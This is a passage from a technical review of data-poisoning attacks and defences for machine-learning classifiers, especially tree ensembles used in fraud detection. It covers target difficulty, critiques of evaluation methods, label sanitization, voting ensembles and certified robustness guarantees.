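To predict which images would be hard to attack, the researchers trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. They call this share "ergodic prediction accuracy". Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest share and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest.

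Part of that gap may come from images the clean model already misclassified. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs for this reason in a later analysis of the wrong classes, but they don't describe the same screening for the comparison above. Another experiment, which started from a pretrained network, gives better evidence because it used only targets that all 100 clean models classified correctly at the end of training. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on 49.8% of the hard targets and 94.7% of the easy ones.

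In a test with ten easy and ten hard targets, attacks on the easy targets had a 70.0% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. On the hard targets, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased success only from 63.8% to 72.5%. A single curve averaged over all 20 targets would describe neither group well, so each group should have its own curve.

The measure is less useful for targets between the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. It also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the targets predicted to be easiest were sometimes the hardest to attack.

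All of this evidence comes from neural networks, mainly on images. For boosted trees, one could record whether a target is classified correctly after each boosting round and across random seeds, or count the genuine training rows that fall in the same leaves as the target. Neither measure has yet been tested as a predictor of attack success against trees.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate on the hardest targets, which is a sensible test of a claim that an attack works on any record. A bank may care more about the easiest targets, because a fraudster with many possible payments can choose those. In the invented case, the 14 successes could be 10 out of 10 easy records and 4 out of 10 hard ones. Reporting both rates gives each reader the figure they need, although the interval for 4 out of 10 is wide, at 17% to 69%.

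### The rules applied to a credit-card study

In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) compared random label flips, "strategic" flips and a backdoor on a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost. They used card payments from September 2013, and poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training data and 15% of the rest. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the decision threshold changes. According to the abstract, the random forest under the backdoor was the most robust combination, with an AUPRC of 0.89, AdaBoost under strategic flips was the most vulnerable, at 0.62, and strategic flipping had the greatest impact of the attacks.

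The metric suits the data. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) describes the widely used set of card payments from that month, in which only 492 of 284,807 transactions (0.17%) are frauds. It recommends the precision-recall curve for such data because the more common ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, can overstate performance when one class is rare.

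AUPRC measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments, so it can't show whether a backdoor worked unless the test payments carry the trigger. A successful backdoor would leave the score on ordinary payments high. The forest's AUPRC of 0.89 could therefore mean either that the attack failed or that the forest learned the trigger perfectly. An attack success rate would show which, but the abstract doesn't report one.

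The two scores also come from different models under different attacks, with no clean scores for comparison. If the clean forest scored 0.99 and clean AdaBoost 0.70, the forest would have lost 0.10 and AdaBoost only 0.08, which would reverse the ranking. AdaBoost's exponential loss makes it a plausible candidate for the most vulnerable model, but the comparison requires the drop in score for each of the nine combinations of model and attack.

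Fashoto and colleagues balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rare class. It picks a fraud case, picks another fraud case that is among the most similar to it, and adds a new row at a random point on the line between them. The results depend on whether SMOTE was applied before or after the data was split into training and test sets, and before or after the poisoning, but the abstract doesn't give the order.

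If SMOTE is applied before the data is split, synthetic rows built from test frauds enter the training set, so the model trains on partial copies of test records. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of the method, cites a review of more than 20 studies on premature birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed once the reviewers split the data first. Of the 71 method papers in the survey, 34 state that they oversampled only the training data and 36 don't specify whether they did. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested SMOTE and class weighting, both applied before the split, and found that only SMOTE inflated the scores. Class weighting creates no new rows, so it can't copy test records into the training set.

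The order of SMOTE and poisoning determines what "5% of the fraudulent data" means. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) split the data 75:25 and had 369 frauds and 213,236 legitimate payments for training. After SMOTE it had 213,236 of each. With that split, 5% of the frauds is 18 rows before SMOTE and 10,662 after it. The 15% of legitimate payments is 31,985 rows in both cases. If the attacker flips all these labels, the class labelled as fraud looks very different in the two orders:

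| Order | Training rows labelled fraud | Share that are legitimate payments or synthetic rows based on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, then SMOTE | 181,269 | about 99% |
| SMOTE, then flip | 234,559 | about 14% |

In the first order, SMOTE oversamples the flipped payments along with the real frauds. Even where all the real payments are legitimate, roughly half of the training rows then carry the fraud label, compared with 15% in the second order. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 might flag many legitimate payments. AUPRC could fail to reflect this, because real frauds may still rank above those payments.

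SMOTE can also copy a backdoor trigger into new rows. If two rows labelled fraud have the same trigger values, every synthetic row between them has those values too. This doesn't happen with rows labelled legitimate, because SMOTE adds no synthetic rows to the larger class.

Oversampling the test set would distort the scores in another way. With random ranking, AUPRC is about equal to the share of frauds in the test set, which is 0.0017 for the original data and 0.5 for a balanced set. A score of 0.62 is therefore far above chance on the original data but close to chance on a balanced set. Precision also changes sharply. A model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set, but about 13% on the original test set in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, which has 123 frauds among 71,202 payments.

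Leaving SMOTE out would avoid these problems and might barely reduce XGBoost's performance. *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance* (2024) split the card data first and reported an F1 of 94.0% without oversampling and 92.6% with SMOTE. These figures appear to be averages over the two classes, because otherwise they would be inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 99.96%. If so, the clean model caught about 83% of the frauds, although its reported recall is 91.5%. A poisoning study should report recall for the fraud class alone, because averaging it with the near-perfect recall on legitimate payments would halve any measured drop.

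A repeat of the credit-card comparison should split the data first, then poison the training rows, and oversample last, if at all. This order matches a real attack, in which the false records are already in the data when the bank prepares it for training. The test set should keep its original share of frauds. For each model, the results should include the clean AUPRC, the loss from each attack, the loss from an equal number of random flips in the same classes, and the share of triggered frauds that the model classifies as legitimate. Small differences would still be hard to interpret. With 123 frauds in the test set, a model that detects 100 of them has a recall of 81%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 87%.

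## Measuring what a defence leaves of the damage

Suppose a fraud filter is 95% accurate when a bank trains it on clean data and 80% accurate after an attack. With a defence in place, the same attack leaves it at 90%. Calzavara and colleagues describe such a result with two figures, where *P* is the score on a clean test set:

$$\text{defence benefit}=P_{\text{defended}}-P_{\text{poisoned}},\qquad \text{residual damage}=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{defended}}.$$

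The benefit here is 10 points and the residual damage is 5, which add up to the 15 points that the undefended model lost under attack.

A third figure is necessary because a defence can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. This clean accuracy drop is the ordinary model's score on clean data minus the score of the defended model trained on the same clean data. If the defended filter reaches 91% on clean data, the drop is 4 points. Only one of the 5 points of residual damage then comes from the poison, and the bank loses the other four even without an attack.

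For a targeted attack, a defence's benefit is how much it lowers the attack success rate, and the residual damage is how far the remaining rate exceeds the clean model's. The defence's harm on clean data is still measured as a loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Relabelling rows by their neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, propose repairing the labels before training. The defender does the following for each training row:

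1. Find the *k* most similar other rows, usually by straight-line distance between their features.
2. Find the most common label among them and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, give the row that label. Otherwise, leave the row alone.

The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

Scattered flips are easy to catch this way. Suppose a region held only one class before the attack, and each label now has a 20% chance of being wrong. With 12 neighbours and η = 0.75, at least nine neighbours must agree, and a flipped row gets its true label back 79% of the time. That rate rises to 93% at η = 0.6 and falls to 27% at η = 0.9.

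Clustered flips can make the procedure change correct labels to false ones. Suppose that in the earlier leaf of 20 positive rows, each row's 19 nearest neighbours are the other 19. With four flips, each flipped row has 16 correct neighbours and three wrong ones, so the procedure corrects its label. With 11 flips, each flipped row has ten wrong neighbours and nine correct ones, and each correct row has 11 wrong neighbours and eight correct ones. At η = 0.5, the procedure keeps all 11 false labels and changes the nine correct ones to match. A threshold of 0.75 would leave all the labels unchanged, but the leaf would still predict the wrong class.

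Paudice and colleagues expect aggressive attacks to flip rows far from the boundary between the classes, where a false label stands out. That is plausible for the linear classifier they tested, but someone attacking trees has a reason to cluster flips in one leaf. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated attack points for future work. An attacker could also target the neighbour vote itself. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm, with a proven bound on its performance, for choosing label flips that mislead nearest-neighbour classification.

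Paudice and colleagues used 100 training rows per run and flipped 20% of the labels with a greedy attack. The attack multiplied the linear classifier's error by 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error back to about its clean level on the breast cancer and Spambase data, and left it slightly higher on the digits. The defender chose *k* with 100 validation rows that the attacker couldn't alter, so the result assumes a small supply of trusted labels.

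Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. Paudice and colleagues argue that this effect should stay small because the procedure mislabels similar shares of both classes. Their classes were roughly balanced, unlike those in fraud data. In a region where 30% of payments are fraudulent, with 12 neighbours and η = 0.6, the procedure would relabel about 72% of the frauds as legitimate and only 1% of the legitimate payments as fraud. A bank that used it could end up training its classifier on many real frauds labelled as legitimate.

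Tables bring another difficulty because distances between rows depend on the units of each column, although a tree's splits don't. If one column holds amounts in cents and another holds a yes-or-no answer, the amounts almost entirely determine which rows count as neighbours, unless the defender rescales the columns first.

### Voting among models trained on separate rows

The other common approach leaves the labels as they are and limits how many models each row can influence. The defender computes a hash of each row, a number that depends only on the row's content, and uses it to assign the row to one of *N* subsets. A separate model, such as a random forest, is trained on each subset, and the models' majority vote decides the prediction.

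Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested this with 3 to 21 forests on four two-class data sets that they had balanced. They flipped 10% to 35% of the training labels at random and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy on Spambase, which had 2,901 training rows.

| Labels flipped | One forest | 3 forests | 9 forests | 21 forests |
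|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 93.4% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| 35% | 77.5% | 83.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% |

Anisetti and colleagues measure damage against the clean accuracy of the same ensemble. By that measure, an ensemble of 21 forests loses no accuracy at a 35% flip rate. It is 4.7 points less accurate than a single forest trained on clean data, but the defence causes that whole gap even without poisoning. The small gains in accuracy under poisoning, such as from 90.1% to 90.9%, are probably noise, because one run on the 725 test rows has a standard error of about one point.

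With 10% of the labels flipped, 21 forests do worse than a single forest with no defence. They start to do better between 10% and 15%, just above the range that Calzavara and colleagues consider realistic. Three forests score only 1.5 points lower than the single forest on clean data and do better than it at 10%. The right number of forests therefore depends on how strong an attack the defender expects.

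Whether the defence helps on average also depends on how likely an attack is. At a 20% flip rate, 21 forests score 2.1 points higher than a single forest, but they score 4.8 points lower when there is no attack. They do better on average only if the chance of such an attack is above 69%. For three forests, the threshold is 33%.

The defence loses less accuracy on clean data when there is more training data. A collection of Android apps with 11,607 training rows gave each of 21 forests about 550 rows to learn from, compared with 138 on Spambase, and the loss on clean data was 1.7 points. At a 35% flip rate, the 21 forests were 96.2% accurate, while the single forest had fallen to 76.3%.

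The benefit probably comes from the forests making different mistakes. Suppose each forest copied the label of the most similar row in its own subset. With 35% of labels wrong, one forest would err 35% of the time, but a majority vote of 21 forests would err only about 8% of the time if their errors were independent. Anisetti and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to each model training on a smaller fraction of poisoned rows. Each forest does see fewer poisoned rows, but on average they make up the same share of its training data.

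The researchers also corrupted features by setting them to zero, moving them out of range or replacing them with values typical of the other class. A single forest lost only about half a point on average from these changes, so the vote could recover almost nothing, and the loss it caused on clean data outweighed any benefit. The computing overhead was moderate. On the Android data, the ensembles trained faster than the single forest because they used 16 processor cores in parallel, but memory use rose from about 1 GB to as much as 3.75 GB.

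### What both defences left of an optimised attack

Voting defends more easily against random label flips than against targeted ones. Calzavara and colleagues tested neighbour relabelling and voting against Timber and its early-stopping version, TES, with 10% of the training labels flipped. They tried 27 settings for relabelling and 32 for voting, and kept those with the highest F1 on validation data. The table gives the F1 lost on the test set without a defence, followed by the benefit and the residual damage for each defence.

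| Data set and attack | F1 lost, no defence | Relabelling: benefit, residual | Voting: benefit, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2, Timber | 0.49 | 0.16, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.38 |
| Musk2, TES | 0.54 | 0.22, 0.32 | 0.14, 0.40 |
| Wine, Timber | 0.40 | 0.23, 0.17 | 0.22, 0.18 |
| Wine, TES | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| Spambase, Timber | 0.22 | 0.08, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.06 |
| Spambase, TES | 0.17 | 0.03, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.11 |
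| Breast-Cancer, Timber | 0.25 | 0.22, 0.03 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| Breast-Cancer, TES | 0.14 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.02 |

Each defence restored an average of 0.15 of F1. The residual damage averaged 0.17 with relabelling and 0.16 with voting. The table doesn't include defended models trained on clean data, so it doesn't show how much of that residual damage the defences would cause even without poisoning.

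The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On Breast-Cancer, voting undid all of Timber's damage. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the good results there to the simplicity of the data, since a single split already gives an F1 of 0.95. On Musk2, relabelling undid only a third of the damage, and voting less than a quarter.

This is probably partly because the attacker could flip about two thirds of the positives in Musk2 but only 16% in Breast-Cancer. Both defences rely on most labels being correct. If two thirds of the labels in a positive region are wrong, most of a point's neighbours there have false labels. False labels also outnumber correct ones in that region in most of the hashed subsets, because hashing spreads them evenly.

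The test also favoured the defender, because Timber selected flips to damage an undefended forest and the researchers tuned the defences afterwards. An attacker who expected relabelling could test candidate flips by measuring the damage after relabelling and retraining. This search would reject isolated flips that the defence repairs and look for groups that survive it. Since the attacker could also reuse Timber's flips, the residual damage in the table is closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

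*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) makes the general case that attacks can be adapted to defeat defences that clean the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that such defences fail against adapted attacks. An evaluation of a defence therefore needs at least one attack whose designer knew how the defence works and which settings it uses, though a defence that withstands that attack may still fail against a better one.

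### A guarantee from counting votes

An advantage of voting among separately trained models is that the vote count alone can guarantee that no attack up to a certain size will change the prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved this for models trained on subsets of the training data chosen by hashing.

Suppose 51 models vote on a payment, and 38 classify it as fraud and 13 as legitimate. Each altered training example reaches only one model, so it can reverse at most one vote. After 12 alterations, the vote is still at least 26 to 25 for fraud. Thirteen could change the result, but only if each one reverses the vote of a different model.

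In general, if the winning class has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>, the result withstands

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

alterations, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender calculates this for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

What counts as one alteration depends on the change:

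- Adding or removing a row affects one subset.
- Flipping a label affects one subset if the hash ignores labels. Otherwise the row may move from one subset to another and affect two models.
- Changing a feature can also move the row, so it can affect two models.

The 38-to-13 vote therefore withstands 12 injections but only six changes to the features of existing rows.

The proof requires that a row's subset depend on that row alone. If the defender assigned rows to subsets in turn, one injected row could shift every row after it and change all 51 models. Anisetti and colleagues do something similar after hashing, when they reassign the rows from each subset to make the training sets equal in size. Flipping a label doesn't change these assignments because they hash only the features, but injecting a row could, so the simple guarantee wouldn't cover injections into their ensemble.

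Overlapping subsets also weaken the guarantee. The voting defence in the Timber study allowed up to 40 subsets, each with up to 20% of the rows. At those limits, a row appears in eight subsets on average. If each alteration reaches eight models, the 38-to-13 vote withstands only one.

Training must also produce the same model every time from the same rows, so Levine and Feizi sort the rows and fix the random seeds. If a bank uses the labels of the whole table to apply SMOTE or select features before splitting the data, one altered row can influence every model. The bank would have to do these steps separately within each subset.

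The proof makes no other assumption about the models. Each one could be a random forest, an XGBoost model or a single tree, and the attacker may know the hash function and all the settings. The guarantee also holds when the bank has only the poisoned table. If that table differs from the clean one by no more than 12 alterations, models trained on the clean table would give the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors if the trigger doesn't fool the ensemble without any poisoning.

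A prediction that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong. Studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose predictions are guaranteed to withstand a given number of alterations. Levine and Feizi could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where models trained on small subsets are much less accurate.

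Small subsets are the main price of a large guarantee. To withstand *m* alterations, even a unanimous vote needs about 2*m* models. If *m* is a share *b* of the training set, each model gets only about 1/(2*b*) rows, however large the table is:

| Guaranteed share of the training set | Most rows each model can have |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 |
| 1% | about 50 |
| 0.1% | about 500 |

A fraud model trained on five payments would be useless, so this kind of guarantee can't cover an attack as large as Timber's. It suits small targeted attacks better. In the earlier example, 21 injected rows reversed a leaf in a training set of 100,000. A unanimous vote of 43 models would withstand those 21 rows, and each model would still train on about 2,300. But if frauds are rare, each model's training data may include only a few.

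On Spambase, the 21 forests kept their accuracy after about 1,015 random flips, but the vote count can't guarantee any single prediction against more than 10, even if all the forests agree. Random flips spread their harm over many predictions, whereas the guarantee allows for an attacker who uses every flip to do the most damage to one prediction. Because the experiment tested only one weak attack and the guarantee covers at most 10 flips, the two results don't show what the best attack with 100 flips would do.

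*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that uses each row in several models according to a fixed plan, which gives larger guarantees than training the models on separate subsets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the base model is the one that learns from the fewest examples. A defender using trees would then choose a base model mainly for its accuracy on small samples.

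### Tighter guarantees for some models

The vote count assumes that one altered row can always reverse a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption in EnsembleCert, a method that covers label flips only. For each model, it takes the smallest number of flips that would change that model's vote, or a proven lower bound on that number. It then uses these numbers to find the smallest total number of flips that could change the overall result.

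Suppose that in the 38-to-13 vote, ten of the 38 models would change their votes after one flip and the other 28 only after four. The attacker has to change 13 votes, so the attack that needs the fewest flips targets the ten weak models and three of the others. That takes 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 flips, so the guarantee rises from 12 flips to 21.

With this information, fewer and larger subsets can be better. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee among correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 subsets and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 subsets and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had better certified accuracy than the ensemble, so splitting the data can reduce provable robustness.

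Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained these results for neural networks and for linear classifiers that average over random label changes. They did not test trees. The best results are for infinitely wide networks, which are mathematically equivalent to simpler models, and they hold only approximately for real networks. The combining step would work for trees in principle, but it needs a proven minimum for the number of label flips that change each tree model's prediction. One flip may be enough to change the prediction of a deep tree that gives a single row its own leaf, and EnsembleCert would then add nothing to the ordinary vote count.

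### Proofs for a single tree

Antidote, a tool presented in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019), can sometimes prove that a single tree's prediction withstands added rows, without splitting the training data. It assumes that an attacker may have added up to *n* of the training rows, and checks whether removing any *n* or fewer rows could change the prediction for a given input.

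In their example, a tree trained on 13 points makes one split, and the input falls on the side with seven white points and two black ones. Checking every way to remove up to two points would require training 92 trees. Antidote instead works with counts. The same split remains one of the best whichever two points are removed. Removing two white points leaves five white out of seven, or 71%, and removing both black points leaves 100% white. White keeps its majority in every case, so removing up to two points cannot change the prediction.

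Larger trees have more splits that could become the best if some training points were removed. Antidote must follow all of them, but only along the path the input takes. When it merges several possibilities to save time, its ranges become wider and may include outcomes no real attack could produce. Antidote's proofs are therefore always valid, but a prediction may be safe even when Antidote finds no proof.

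Drews and colleagues tested trees one to four levels deep. For trees two levels deep, trained on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions safe against 64 added images, about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10<sup>174</sup> possible training sets.

Verification time rises steeply with tree depth. For black-and-white versions of the images, it averaged 0.5 seconds at two levels, 32 seconds at three and 933 seconds at four. With greyscale pixels and three levels, every attempt exceeded the one-hour limit, even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. XGBoost's default trees can be deeper than four levels, and each depends on the ones before it, so verifying a boosted model this way would be far harder.

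Calzavara and colleagues cite two papers on verifying decision trees against poisoning, and say they know of no robust training method specifically for tree ensembles. Exact proofs have since become possible for wide neural networks. LabelCert (2025) handles a few hundred training examples, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended its approach to data sets the size of MNIST and CIFAR-10. These proofs depend on the mathematics of wide networks and don't carry over to trees. A defender with boosted trees can still use the vote count, which requires no analysis of the trees.
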